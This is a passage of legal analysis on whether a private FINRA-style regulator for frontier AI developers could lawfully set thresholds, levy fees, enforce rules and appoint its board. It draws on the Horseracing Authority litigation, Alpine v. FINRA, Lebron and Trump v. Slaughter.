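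Raising Google's initial threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOPs would release a member whose largest model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. Lowering it to 10²⁵ would bring in smaller companies that had no say in the rules. If established developers controlled the threshold, lowering it would look much like *Carter Coal*, where large producers governed unwilling smaller ones.

Supporters could cite *Currin*, where a private vote decided which tobacco markets came under federal inspection. But Congress had defined the question and set the required majority, and the Secretary of Agriculture wrote the standards. An AI body that set its own test for who belongs would be doing much more than the voters in *Currin*, who could only vote yes or no.

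It would be safer for Congress to describe the danger in the statute, the private body to recommend a threshold, and the agency to adopt it as its own rule. Google's option of letting the National Institute of Standards and Technology set the threshold is also sound, because the Institute is part of the Commerce Department. Agency approval would cause little delay, since a membership threshold does not have to change as often as a test.

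### Can a private body fix its own fees?

Most versions of the plan make the industry pay, so someone has to set the amount. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax and forbids the government to spend Treasury money without an appropriation. Critics argue that a compulsory levy set by a private board bypasses both clauses.

*Consumers' Research* answers much of the objection about tax. The challengers wanted Congress to specify a rate or a maximum amount whenever it lets an agency raise revenue. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement and said the nondelegation doctrine applies in the same way to taxes and fees. The statute told the FCC to collect "sufficient" contributions, which the Court read to mean enough to run the programmes and no more. Congress could likewise authorise charges sufficient to cover the cost of testing and examining frontier developers.

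Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued in dissent that Congress must normally set a tax's rate. He accepted looser rules for fees, which pay for a benefit to the payer or a cost that the payer imposes. A developer's share of the cost of testing its own models would probably count as a fee even on his view, but a charge on developers to retrain workers who lost their jobs to AI would look like a tax.

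The private body still cannot set the charge alone. The FCC approves both the budget of the private body that assists it and the final rate. The Horseracing Authority has more freedom, because the FTC does not approve its budget and the Authority can collect fees directly from people in racing when a state declines to remit them. The Fifth Circuit did not think this invalidated the rulemaking, but it noted that the parties had barely contested the point. An AI statute should follow the FCC's example, and the agency should approve the formula as well as the total, because a flat charge of $50 million per developer would be trivial for Google but might put a start-up out of business.

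A charge that Congress has not clearly authorised is open to legal challenge, as a current dispute in finance shows. In *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress*, Cotton, Hagerty and colleagues (2026) argue that the SEC has bypassed Congress's control over taxing and spending in the way it funds the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of securities trades that the SEC created by regulation. The database has cost $1 billion so far, and they expect it to cost $150 million a year to run. They also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to settle matters of great economic and political importance.

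That argument would be dangerous for an AI body that an agency set up under an older statute, but much weaker against a new law that expressly created the levy and stated its purpose. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau outside annual appropriations, because Congress had authorised the source and purpose of the money by law.

### Is the present rule too lenient, or does it have no basis at all?

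Some originalists, who read the Constitution according to its meaning when it was adopted, want a much stricter rule. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, published by the Cato Institute, traces the idea to John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* and to an old legal maxim that someone who holds a delegated power may not delegate it again. On this view, the people delegated their lawmaking power to Congress, so Congress may not pass it to anyone else. Gorsuch's dissent adds that voters can punish a member of Congress for a bad law but can do little to an official who writes a bad rule.

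Defenders of delegation reply that Congress has delegated power from the start. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority in *Consumers' Research*, lists examples from the 1790s. Congress let officials grant patents for inventions they thought "sufficiently useful and important", let the President impose trade embargoes, and let federal commissioners adjust property-tax assessments as they thought just. Gorsuch answers that most such laws concerned foreign affairs or matters that traditionally belonged to the executive, and did not let officials make general rules for private conduct. His answer is plausible for the embargoes but less so for the tax commissioners.

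All of those examples involve public officials, so they do little to defend a private regulator. Alito made the originalist argument against private power in a 2015 case about the passenger railway Amtrak. He wrote that the Constitution vests legislative power in Congress and executive power in the President, and vests neither in private entities. In 2025, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson found nothing in the same text that bars every private delegation. She cited research by the law professor Alexander Volokh, who calls the federal private nondelegation doctrine a myth. She still joined the majority, and no other justice joined her concurrence.

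The disagreement over the doctrine's basis affects how much supervision an independent board needs. If the doctrine is about due process, the fault in *Carter Coal* was that competitors had a stake in the outcome, and a board with no such stake might need less supervision. If it is about who may hold public power, even an impartial board needs an agency supervising it. The majority in *Consumers' Research* said that a law violates the private nondelegation doctrine when it "allows non-governmental entities to govern", which fits the second reading better. It would therefore be unwise to draft an AI statute that relies on independent directors instead of agency control.

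Supporters of an AI body might also cite national security, where Kavanaugh says the ordinary doctrine has played a more limited role. But his reason is that the President has his own constitutional authority in that field. A private board has no such authority, so the argument helps the supervising agency more than the board.

Gorsuch's stricter rule would also restrict government agencies, not just private regulators. Congress could let others find facts and fill in details, but it could not let them make the rules that govern private conduct. Congress itself might then have to decide which dangers are intolerable and what a developer must do about them. A laboratory, public or private, could probably still measure whether a model had reached a danger level written into the statute, but a government agency might not be allowed broad power to choose that level.

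## May a private body investigate and punish companies?

Federal courts now accept the Horseracing Authority's role in writing rules but disagree about whether it may enforce them. The Sixth Circuit upheld its enforcement powers in *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025), and the Fifth Circuit struck them down six months later, in June 2026. Hassabis's Standards Body would face the same disagreement once it could block releases.

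Most doping cases in horse racing begin with another private organisation, the Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit, which works for the Authority. It tests horses, sometimes without notice, investigates, and brings charges. An accused trainer can accept the charge or go to an arbitrator, whose ruling counts as the Authority's final decision. The government becomes involved only after that. An administrative law judge can decide the case afresh for the FTC, the commissioners can choose to review the judge's decision, and the case can then go to a federal court. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), an article by a law firm with clients in racing, points out that fines and suspensions remain in force during this long process unless the judge or the FTC chooses to pause them.

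### The Fifth Circuit: review comes too late

Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan, who wrote the Fifth Circuit's opinion, asked whether the Authority was subordinate to the FTC in enforcing rules, as he had asked about its rulemaking. He treated investigating, searching, charging, fining and suing as executive power, which the Constitution gives to the President. The Horseracing Act lets the Authority do all of these without asking the FTC. In Duncan's reading, it also gives the FTC no power to call off an investigation or withdraw a charge.

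Duncan acknowledged that the Authority's best reply was that the FTC can reverse any penalty. He answered that a reversal comes too late, because by then private investigators have already demanded records, searched property and imposed a fine. In one case, three of them went to a trainer's home to serve notice of an alleged doping violation. By her account, they interrogated her in a small room and searched her barn and her mother's car. The Authority fined her $55,000 and banned her for four years, and she later settled.

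In another case, investigators found two buckets of a banned substance in a veterinarian's trailer two weeks after the ban began. The Authority accepted that he had bought it long before and forgotten about it, but fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. An administrative law judge agreed with the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

Settlements are a particular problem for the Authority's argument, since a trainer who settles never gets a ruling from the FTC. If the process is lawful only because the FTC reviews it, a settled case lacks that safeguard. Duncan compared the Authority to a car enthusiasts' club that a city allows to stop speeding drivers and write tickets. The police might cancel some of the tickets later, but everyone would still say that the club was enforcing the speed limit.

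The Act also lets the Authority ask a federal court for an injunction, and the FTC has no say in that decision before or after it is made. Duncan thought this alone was plainly unconstitutional. The False Claims Act lets private people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it, but the government can take over the lawsuit, veto a settlement or have the case dismissed.

FINRA's position is better than the Horseracing Authority's in several respects. The SEC can discipline FINRA and enforce FINRA's rules itself, and only the SEC can sue violators in federal court. The FTC has no such powers over the Authority. Duncan cautioned, however, that the older appeals decisions in FINRA's favour had considered its rules, and that none had addressed a claim that it exercises executive power.

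### The Sixth Circuit: the agency has the last word

Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton gave more weight to the FTC's review at the end of the process. The FTC can reconsider any penalty from scratch, suspend it during the review, and reverse it. He gives the example of a jockey caught on camera striking a horse too often, a case that requires no search or subpoena (a legal order to produce evidence). The FTC can watch the same film and reach its own conclusion, so the Authority's decision amounts to little more than a recommendation.

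His other argument rests on the FTC's power, since the 2022 amendment, to rewrite the Authority's rules, including its rules of procedure. The FTC could raise the burden of proof, give suspects free lawyers or reduce penalties. It could require the Authority to seek permission before every investigation, and Sutton thought it could even order the Authority to drop a particular investigation.

The Authority had by then proposed a rule requiring it to get the FTC's approval for any subpoena or lawsuit. The FTC adopted the rule on 19 December 2025, two days after the Sixth Circuit ruled. The federal government later told the Supreme Court that, by the Authority's own account, the Authority had never issued a subpoena or sought an injunction (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026, *Brief for the Federal Respondents*).

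Sutton left open whether the Authority could sue on its own initiative. He saw the objection to letting a private body decide whether to sue, but noted that private detectives once served as special policemen and that private lawyers regularly conducted criminal prosecutions. Since the Authority had never filed such a suit, he preferred to wait until it did.

### Does an unused power count as control?

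In Sutton's view, an agency such as the FTC has control over a private enforcer it can restrain, whether or not it chooses to. The danger is that an agency could neglect its job for years and the private body would still count as subordinate. But if control required the agency to act, a law's validity would depend on how actively the current commissioners supervised the private body.

Duncan argued that the FTC lacks the necessary power. The Act requires the FTC, the Authority and the anti-doping organisation to enforce it "each within the scope of their powers and responsibilities", and it assigns investigations, subpoenas and lawsuits to the private bodies. He reasoned that the FTC's power to modify rules does not let it change that division. Under a separate provision on deceptive horse sales, the Authority may only recommend that the FTC bring a case. Duncan took this as evidence that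 Congress knew how to put the FTC in charge of enforcement when it wanted to.

Sutton drew the opposite conclusion from the same text. He reasoned that rewriting the Authority's rules is one of the FTC's own responsibilities, and that Congress kept horse sales with the FTC because the agency normally handles deceptive trading. He also relied on the principle that judges should read a statute in a way that keeps it constitutional where they fairly can.

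On Duncan's reading, the FTC could not lawfully have adopted its December 2025 rule, so the rule cannot save the Act. He wrote that requiring fair procedures would not be enough either, because a private body would still be doing the searching even if the FTC banned unreasonable searches. In an AI statute, Congress could avoid much of this dispute by stating that the agency has the power to stop any investigation, charge or lawsuit. A court that followed Duncan might still object if the private body could act first and the agency could intervene only afterward.

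### What a facial challenge must show

Both courts say that a facial challenge succeeds only if the law would be invalid in all circumstances. Sutton therefore needed just one lawful use of the enforcement powers, and he found it in the example of the filmed jockey. Duncan's objection was that the Act gives enforcement to a private body, and that fault is present every time the Authority acts, however fairly it behaves.

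Sutton accepted that some constitutional faults work this way. For example, if an official was improperly appointed, even a modest use of that official's power is invalid. But he did not think private enforcement was that kind of fault. The judges disagreed because Sutton treated a whole case, ending with the FTC's review, as one use of the law, while Duncan treated each step the Authority takes before the FTC becomes involved as a separate use.

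Sutton has the stronger argument about facial challenges. If the FTC suspends a penalty for a filmed offence until it has reviewed the film, the private body has done very little governing. But Sutton repeatedly called the Authority's penalties "proposed", although they take effect immediately unless the judge or the FTC intervenes. A jockey who serves a 30-day suspension and then wins an appeal has still lost 30 days of work on a private body's orders. That jockey's challenge would be much harder to dismiss than the states' challenge to the whole Act.

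A later challenger could also dispute what all the parties in the Sixth Circuit case accepted, that private enforcement is lawful if the private body is subordinate. Sutton said that whether subordination is always enough raises complex questions. If some executive powers can never leave the government, even a closely supervised AI body could not lawfully use them.

### Alpine: a company that FINRA tried to expel

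The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, considered the problem in a case brought by a brokerage, Alpine Securities. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine's expulsion after finding, among other things, that it had misused customers' money. The panel also ordered Alpine to stop the misconduct. Alpine appealed within FINRA, which put the expulsion on hold but left the second order in force. In 2023 FINRA alleged that Alpine had broken that order tens of thousands of times, and began an expedited proceeding to expel it. This time an expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it. Alpine sued and asked the courts to stop the proceeding while its lawsuit continued.

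In November 2024, the D.C. Circuit ruled partly for Alpine in *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*. Judge Patricia Millett, writing for a majority of two, found that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that FINRA may not expel a firm before the SEC has reviewed the merits. The majority reasoned that review is an "academic exercise" once a brokerage has shut down. The SEC can suspend an expulsion at a firm's request, but the majority did not accept this as a substitute for full review. The court allowed FINRA to continue its hearing, provided that no expulsion took effect before the SEC had reviewed it.

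This was a preliminary ruling, so the court judged only whether Alpine was likely to win, and its order covered only expulsion. The majority did not decide whether FINRA may investigate firms, hold hearings or impose smaller penalties, or whether its hearing officers must be appointed as federal officers. To get a wider order at that stage, Alpine had to show that the hearing itself would do it irreparable harm, and it had not done so.

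Judge Justin Walker agreed that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC reviewed the decision, but he would have stopped the whole expedited proceeding. In his view, FINRA was using executive power that belongs to the government, and having to defend itself before a body with no right to judge it injures a company. His position is close to Duncan's and would threaten much of FINRA's everyday work. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, and the trial court ruled on the case in 2026.

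*Alpine* conflicts less with Sutton's opinion than it first appears to. Oklahoma cited the case against the Horseracing Authority, and Sutton replied that it showed how such disputes should reach a court. If the Authority forced a company to close before the FTC could review the decision, the company could bring an as-applied challenge. So even the court that upheld private enforcement sees a constitutional problem if a penalty puts a company out of business before any official has reviewed the penalty.

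### The Supreme Court has three petitions

The Eighth Circuit, which covers seven states in the Midwest and the South, upheld the Authority's enforcement powers in September 2024. Judge Raymond Gruender dissented on enforcement, agreeing with the Fifth Circuit. The Supreme Court later set aside the Eighth Circuit's decision, and the Eighth Circuit had not issued a new one by July 2026, according to FBT Gibbons.

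These disputes have done little to interrupt the Authority's work. In October 2024, in *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, Inc. v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective*, the Supreme Court suspended the Fifth Circuit's earlier ruling against enforcement, with Jackson (2024) dissenting. The Fifth Circuit put its June 2026 judgment on hold after ruling. In July the Act therefore remained in force in Texas and Mississippi, though not in Louisiana, where separate litigation blocks it. The Authority called the June ruling "expected" and said it would wait for the Supreme Court's final decision, according to the Daily Racing Form.

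Both sides have asked the Supreme Court to review the rulings they lost. The states that lost in the Sixth Circuit filed their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Drummond, West and colleagues, 2026) on 15 May 2026. The docket, *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al* (Supreme Court, 2026), records two extensions of the time to respond, the second to 28 August. On 10 and 14 August, the Authority and the federal government filed their own petitions against the Fifth Circuit's ruling.

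In their response of 28 August, Sauer and colleagues asked the Court to hear the two petitions from the Fifth Circuit and hold the states' petition until it had decided those. They argued that the states also want to reopen the rulemaking question, on which the appeals courts no longer disagree. The Trump administration, parts of which want a private regulator for AI, was thus asking the Court to uphold private enforcement in horse racing.

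Sauer and colleagues argue that the Authority's final penalties would be lawful even if its investigations raise constitutional concerns, and that this is enough to defeat a facial challenge. A ruling on that ground would uphold the Horseracing Act without approving private searches or subpoenas. A frontier developer could still contest an AI body's first demand for the developer's internal records.

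Without a Supreme Court ruling, the outcome would depend heavily on where a developer sued. A company based in Texas, such as Elon Musk's SpaceX, could sue in the Fifth Circuit. Most other leading American developers are in California, where the federal appeals court has not ruled on the Horseracing Act's enforcement provisions. For an AI statute to survive everywhere, Congress would have to draft it to satisfy the strictest court.

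### How risky would each power be for an AI body?

The table applies the three courts' reasoning to an AI body that acts on its own authority and faces review by an agency afterwards. None of the three courts has considered such a body, so the entries are predictions. The acts are listed from least to most legally risky.

| Act | Fifth Circuit | Sixth Circuit | D.C. Circuit, after *Alpine* | Legal risk |
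|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request records, with no penalty for refusing | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Very low |
| Test a model that the developer has submitted | Probably lawful | Lawful | Probably lawful | Low |
| Publish a failing result | Uncertain | Probably lawful | Uncertain if the damage is lasting | Moderate |
| Demand records under threat of a penalty | Unlawful | Survives a facial challenge | Undecided | Substantial |
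| Impose a fine | Unlawful | Survives a facial challenge | Undecided, but a fine can be repaid | Substantial |
| Suspend a release | Unlawful | Open to an as-applied challenge | Doubtful if the delay does lasting harm | High |
| Expel a developer from a compulsory body | Unlawful | Open to an as-applied challenge | Probably unlawful | Very high |

A private body uses no governmental power when it requests records that a developer is free to withhold. The constitutional risk rises if the body can punish the developer for refusing. FINRA has no subpoena power, but its rules require members to hand over documents, and it can suspend or bar people who refuse. If an AI body copied this arrangement, the Fifth Circuit's objection would apply to the threat of punishment as much as to a formal subpoena.

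Testing is constitutionally safer because measuring a model does not by itself require anyone to do anything. But the body needs access to the model. It is providing a service if the developer grants access voluntarily, but its testing is much closer to a search if it can enter the company's offices or connect to its servers without consent. A government agency could order the developer to provide access and leave the testing to the private body's engineers.

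A private body can ordinarily publish its opinions, but a failing result on an official AI test carries more legal risk, for two reasons. Congress might ban the sale of models that fail, so the result itself would keep a model off the market. Even without such a ban, a developer could lose customers and investors within hours of publication, and a later correction might not undo the harm. By contrast, the telephone fund's projections had no legal "or, indeed, practical" effect until the FCC adopted them. Sending the result to the agency before publishing it would reduce the risk considerably.

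The courts disagree most clearly about fines. Under Sutton's reasoning, a fine should usually survive if the agency can review it afresh and suspend it in the meantime, but under Duncan's, the private body has already exercised executive power when it imposes the fine. *Alpine* would help a developer less against a fine than against expulsion, because the agency can order a refund, unless the developer is a start-up and the fine is large enough to close it.

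Suspending a release is harder to defend because review may come too late. Suppose the body blocks a model for 30 days and the agency takes 90 days to review the decision. The suspension will have ended two months before the agency rules, and a rival may have released a similar model and won the customers. Even if the agency finds that the suspension was wrong, it can't undo the delay. That isn't as final as closing a brokerage, so a court following *Alpine* might allow a short delay. An indefinite suspension would be much closer to expulsion.

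Expulsion is dangerous only if developers need to be members, and they would not need to join a voluntary body such as the planned SAFA. If a statute made membership a condition of releasing a frontier model in the United States, expulsion would put a developer out of that market, as it would have put Alpine out of the securities business. Expulsion is the only penalty on which the three courts come close to agreeing.

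Requiring an official's approval before a penalty takes effect would answer most of these objections, and it would be easier in AI than in horse racing. The Fifth Circuit counted 3,307 rulings on the Authority's website by June 2026, more than two a day since its first programme began. An agency would need a large staff to examine each ruling closely in advance. An AI body with a dozen members might bring a handful of serious cases a year, few enough for an official to read each file and decide the case.

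## Must the people who run such a body be appointed as federal officers?

Even if a federal official approved every serious penalty, private staff would still write the rules, examine developers and hear the cases against them. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026), Zac Morgan argues that the Constitution forbids this. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, a public-interest law firm that promotes free markets. He objects that FINRA enforces federal law through people whom no constitutional officer appointed. Because "the presidency can't be privatized," he concludes that neither FINRA nor a copy of it for AI is constitutional.

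He relies on the Appointments Clause, the part of the Constitution that says how people with significant federal power must be appointed. The President nominates "Officers of the United States" and the Senate confirms them. Congress can let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers, who work under other officers. Nobody at FINRA, from the governors to the hearing officers, was appointed in any of these ways.

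Under the private nondelegation doctrine, close supervision by an agency can make a private regulator lawful. In Morgan's view, however, even a well-supervised enforcer must be properly appointed.

### The steps of the argument

Morgan's case has three premises:

- Enforcing federal law against private parties is executive power.
- Anyone who holds significant executive power is an officer of the United States.
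- Officers need an appointment under the Clause and must answer to the President.

After the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), it is hard to deny that enforcement is executive power. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency carrying out Congress's mandate against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it." He counted making binding rules, investigating businesses and judging cases in-house as executive power, and FINRA does all three. Andrews and Morgan (2026) point out in *Brief of Washington Legal Foundation as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner and Vacatur* that FINRA applies federal securities law as well as its own rules. They concede that FINRA has limited power to collect its fines in federal court, but it can still end a broker's career.

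The premise about officers is more doubtful. The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that people with "significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States" are officers. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), it held that the SEC's administrative law judges, who hear cases inside the agency, meet that test. Judge Justin Walker, who wanted to halt FINRA's whole expedited proceeding against Alpine Securities, called FINRA's hearing officers "near carbon copies" of those judges.

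FINRA's defenders often cite the SEC's final say over its decisions, but that would not exempt its officials from the Appointments Clause if FINRA were a government body. The SEC could also review the decisions of the judges in *Lucia*, but they were still officers. Review by a superior makes someone an inferior officer, who can be appointed by a simpler process but must still be appointed under the Clause. FINRA's defence therefore depends on a different argument, that the Clause covers only government offices and FINRA is private.

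The Fifth Circuit accepted that reply for the Horseracing Authority in June 2026. It reasoned that *Buckley* and *Lucia* concerned which people already in the government were officers, and so had no bearing on people outside it. But the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, had argued in a 2007 opinion that the Clause applies to anyone with significant and continuing government authority, whoever employs them. The judges answered that only the Supreme Court could adopt that theory.

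### When does a corporation count as government?

Calling a corporation private does not settle the matter. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the passenger railway Amtrak had to respect the First Amendment even though it was nominally private. Otherwise, the Court said, the government could evade its constitutional obligations "by simply resorting to the corporate form." Under the *Lebron* test, a corporation is part of the government if the government:

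- created it by a special law,
- did so to further governmental objectives, and
- keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

The table applies the test to four existing bodies and two possible AI bodies. The last two rows are predictions.

| | Created by special law? | Who chooses the board? | Part of the government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amtrak | Yes | The President chooses most of it | Yes |
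| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Yes | The SEC | Yes |
| FINRA | No | Member firms and the board itself | No, according to the courts so far |
| Horseracing Authority | No | The Authority itself | No, according to the Fifth Circuit |
| AI body that Congress creates, with a board mostly appointed by an agency | Yes | Mostly the agency | Probably yes |
| AI body that developers incorporate and Congress later recognises | No | Members and the board itself | Probably no |

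The accounting board is the closest thing to a government-run version of FINRA. Congress created it in 2002 to police the firms that audit public companies. The statute calls it private, but the SEC appoints its five members. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), both sides agreed that the board was part of the government, so the Court did not decide the question. The SEC could remove board members only for cause, and the Court assumed that the President could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. The Court struck down this double protection but left the board in place, and it accepted that the SEC could appoint the members as inferior officers. So a corporation can lawfully regulate an industry as part of the government if its leaders are properly appointed and the President can control them.

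The Fifth Circuit found that the Horseracing Authority did not meet this test. The Authority's founders incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the Horseracing Act, and its own nominating committee selects its directors. The court also found that the founders had created it as a private association to deal with doping and safety, not to further governmental objectives. This is the least convincing part of the ruling, because the Act recognises the Authority for the purpose of "developing and implementing" a federal programme. But the Authority would have failed the test anyway, because no special law created it and the government appoints none of its directors.

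FINRA passes as private for similar reasons, since private founders incorporated it and no official appoints its governors.

A weakness in this defence is that *Lebron* identified one kind of corporation that is part of the government, which does not mean that every other kind is private. Gulf Coast Racing, the company that brought the Appointments Clause claim against the Horseracing Authority, argued that *Lebron* was not the only test for whether a corporation is part of the government. The Fifth Circuit thought a lower court could not bypass the Supreme Court's framework, but the Supreme Court can extend it. In a 2015 case about Amtrak, the Court wrote that "the practical reality of federal control and supervision" outweighs a statute's description of a body as private.

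A court that looked for practical control would find much of it at FINRA, since the SEC can rewrite any FINRA rule and review any FINRA penalty. Andrews and Morgan quote Hester Peirce, later an SEC commissioner, who wrote in 2015 that FINRA was "difficult to distinguish from its patron agency." This makes an AI body harder to design, because each power that Congress gives the supervising agency to satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine also helps critics argue that the body is part of the government.

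The appointments and private delegation objections can't both succeed against the same body, because the first requires it to be part of the government and the second requires it to be private. The horse owners who sued over private delegation called Gulf Coast's appointments theory "fundamentally incompatible" with their own. An AI developer could still plead both as alternatives, and would need to win on only one.

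Gulf Coast also warned that, if *Lebron* is the test, Congress could avoid the Clause entirely by giving all executive power to a private corporation. The Fifth Circuit answered that the private nondelegation doctrine would prevent this, and it used that doctrine to strike down the Authority's enforcement powers.

### Alpine, Black and Kielczewski

Alpine's lawsuit returned to the trial court after the Supreme Court declined in June 2025 to hear it. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) reports that the Justice Department had advised the justices not to take the case, calling it an "especially poor vehicle for review" because Alpine had already won relief on its nondelegation claim. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* notes that the administration did not defend FINRA's structure in that filing.

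On 23 April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's complaint, ruling for FINRA on seven of eight counts and finding that she had no jurisdiction over the eighth (AltsWire, *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*). She wrote that under *Lebron* "the question is not close" (quoted in FINRA, *Order Denying Respondent's Motion to Dismiss on Constitutional Grounds*, 2026). FINRA is private, so the Appointments Clause does not apply to it and the President has no constitutional authority to supervise it.

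Howell added that the SEC, not FINRA, has the power to shut people out of the securities market, and that it may do so "upon FINRA's recommendation," according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. But the penalty can take effect before the SEC has reviewed it, so "recommendation" is too mild a word.

FINRA barred Frank Black, a North Carolina broker, for life, and he appealed to the SEC in May 2019. The SEC did not set the bar aside until December 2023, according to *Black v. SEC* (2026), a decision of the US District Court for the Western District of North Carolina. People with no federal appointment had therefore kept him out of his profession for more than four and a half years. Black argued that the Appointments Clause required FINRA's officers and governors to be appointed under its terms, but the district court dismissed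 his lawsuit in March 2026 without deciding the question. By then his case was before a federal appeals court, and the judge concluded that the district court had lost jurisdiction over it within the past couple of weeks.

Other courts have decided the question in FINRA's favor. In February 2026 a federal court in Texas adopted a magistrate judge's conclusion that the Appointments Clause does not apply, because FINRA is not part of the government under *Lebron*. In May a FINRA hearing officer, Brian Craig, cited that case and Howell's when he rejected the same argument from a broker, though he was in effect ruling on his own appointment.

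Alpine's lawyer said the firm would appeal Howell's ruling to the D.C. Circuit. That court left the Appointments Clause question open in 2024, and another case already before it, *Kielczewski v. SEC*, raises the same question. FINRA (2021) found that William Kielczewski had sold interests in a hedge fund without telling his employer, made false statements to his employer and caused it to file misleading forms. A hearing panel suspended him for 18 months, and FINRA's appeal body upheld the findings but changed the penalties.

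Kielczewski took the case to the SEC and asked in 2023 to challenge how FINRA appoints and removes its hearing officers, according to the SEC's *Order Granting Motion to Submit Supplemental Briefing* (2023). The SEC ruled against him in December 2025, reasoning that the government neither created FINRA nor chooses its leaders. He petitioned the D.C. Circuit in January 2026. Andrews and Morgan filed their brief supporting him on 22 July, when the court had not yet scheduled oral argument.

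Kielczewski's case avoids the problem that the Justice Department saw in Alpine's, because it concerns a final penalty rather than a preliminary order. But FINRA also has a stronger defense on the facts, because the SEC reviewed and upheld what it did. If Kielczewski wins anyway, review like the SEC's will not protect a similar AI body from the same objection.

### What *Slaughter* changed

Howell and the Fifth Circuit both wrote before the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. In March 2025 President Trump had fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The FTC's statute allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." He did not accuse them of any of these, and Slaughter sued.

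The Court ruled for the President, six to three. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, who needs help to use it. The officers who help him "exercise the President's power, not their own," so he must be able to dismiss them. Roberts relied on the First Congress, which concluded in 1789 that the President could remove department heads without the Senate's consent, and on a 1926 decision that agreed. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from removal. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, saw no evidence that the founders had adopted a general rule of removal at will.

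After this decision, Thomas sees a private board as the most robust protection against "partisan whiplash" because the President cannot dismiss it. Andrews and Morgan object to that same feature. They call FINRA a roadmap for evading *Slaughter* and imagine Congress replacing the FTC with a "Federal Trade Corporation," a nonprofit that could cancel any company's licence to do business across state lines. But they say this corporation would surely violate the private nondelegation doctrine. If so, it would be unconstitutional even if the courts upheld FINRA.

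*Slaughter* concerned officers the President could appoint, and the Court was not asked about private regulators. But Roberts wrote that the "quintessentially executive" power to go to court to enforce the law "may not be cleaved off" from the executive branch. A judge who applied that sentence to all enforcement would struggle to explain why Congress may give a private board enforcement power that it may not give an independent commission.

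The Court left some exceptions open and did not decide whether the President can fire the leaders of the Federal Reserve, which may follow the tradition of the early national banks. Andrews and Morgan argue that FINRA has no such history, since the government had no part in the Buttonwood Agreement and made SRO membership compulsory for virtually all securities traders only in 1983. A new AI body would also lack such a history.

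Another exception could help an AI body with modest powers. Roberts noted that Congress has chartered many organisations, including the Boy Scouts of America and Georgetown University, without giving them executive power. He also contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature," which can serve Congress's own work. An AI body would have a good argument that it held no executive power if it tested models and reported its findings, but not if it fined developers or blocked releases.

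Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the result. Congress had given independent agencies broad powers on the understanding that the President would not control them, and now he does. To take those powers back, Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto, because a President "keen on his own authority" would refuse to sign the bill. A President who wants control over AI would likewise have little reason to sign a law giving that control to an independent board whose members he can't fire.

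### Who should choose an AI body's board?

The private nondelegation cases seem to favour government appointments. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court counted the FCC's power to appoint the telephone fund's board as evidence of the FCC's control. But the outcome did not depend on whether the private company was part of the government. If Congress created an AI body by statute to protect the public from dangerous models, and an agency appointed most of its board, the body would meet all three conditions in *Lebron* for treating a corporation as part of the government.

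The body would then resemble the accounting board. It could still operate lawfully, but every governor with significant authority would need a valid appointment. Member companies could no longer elect voting governors, the way FINRA's member firms elect seven of theirs, because the Appointments Clause does not allow private companies to appoint officers. Hearing officers would probably need appointments too. The President could remove the governors or order the agency to do so, and the body would lose the independence that Thomas wants.

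On a 23-seat board like FINRA's, the agency would have a majority if it appointed 12 governors. Appointing 11 would technically keep the body private, but Congress would be unwise to allow that many. If the agency also approved the budget and could rewrite every rule, a court might find that it controlled the body in practice, even without appointing a majority of the board.

Thomas proposes a board that chooses its own successors. A nominating committee would put forward candidates for the independent seats, and each would need a majority of both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. The supervising agency could veto a candidate but would not have to confirm anyone. But elsewhere in the article, he lists confirming the board among the agency's functions. The statute would have to settle this, because confirming every member comes closer to appointing them than a veto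 does, which leaves the choice with the board. The agency could still turn a veto into a power to appoint by rejecting every candidate until it got the one it wanted. Congress could reduce that risk by allowing vetoes only on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest.

The first independent governors are harder to choose, because there is no sitting board to approve them. Thomas suggests that the statute could name them or set up a selection committee of industry, agency, civil-society and political representatives. *Lebron* refers to permanent authority over appointments, so letting the government choose only the first governors might not make the body governmental. But if a court later decided that the governors were officers, a statute naming them would be invalid, because the Appointments Clause gives Congress no power to appoint officers itself.

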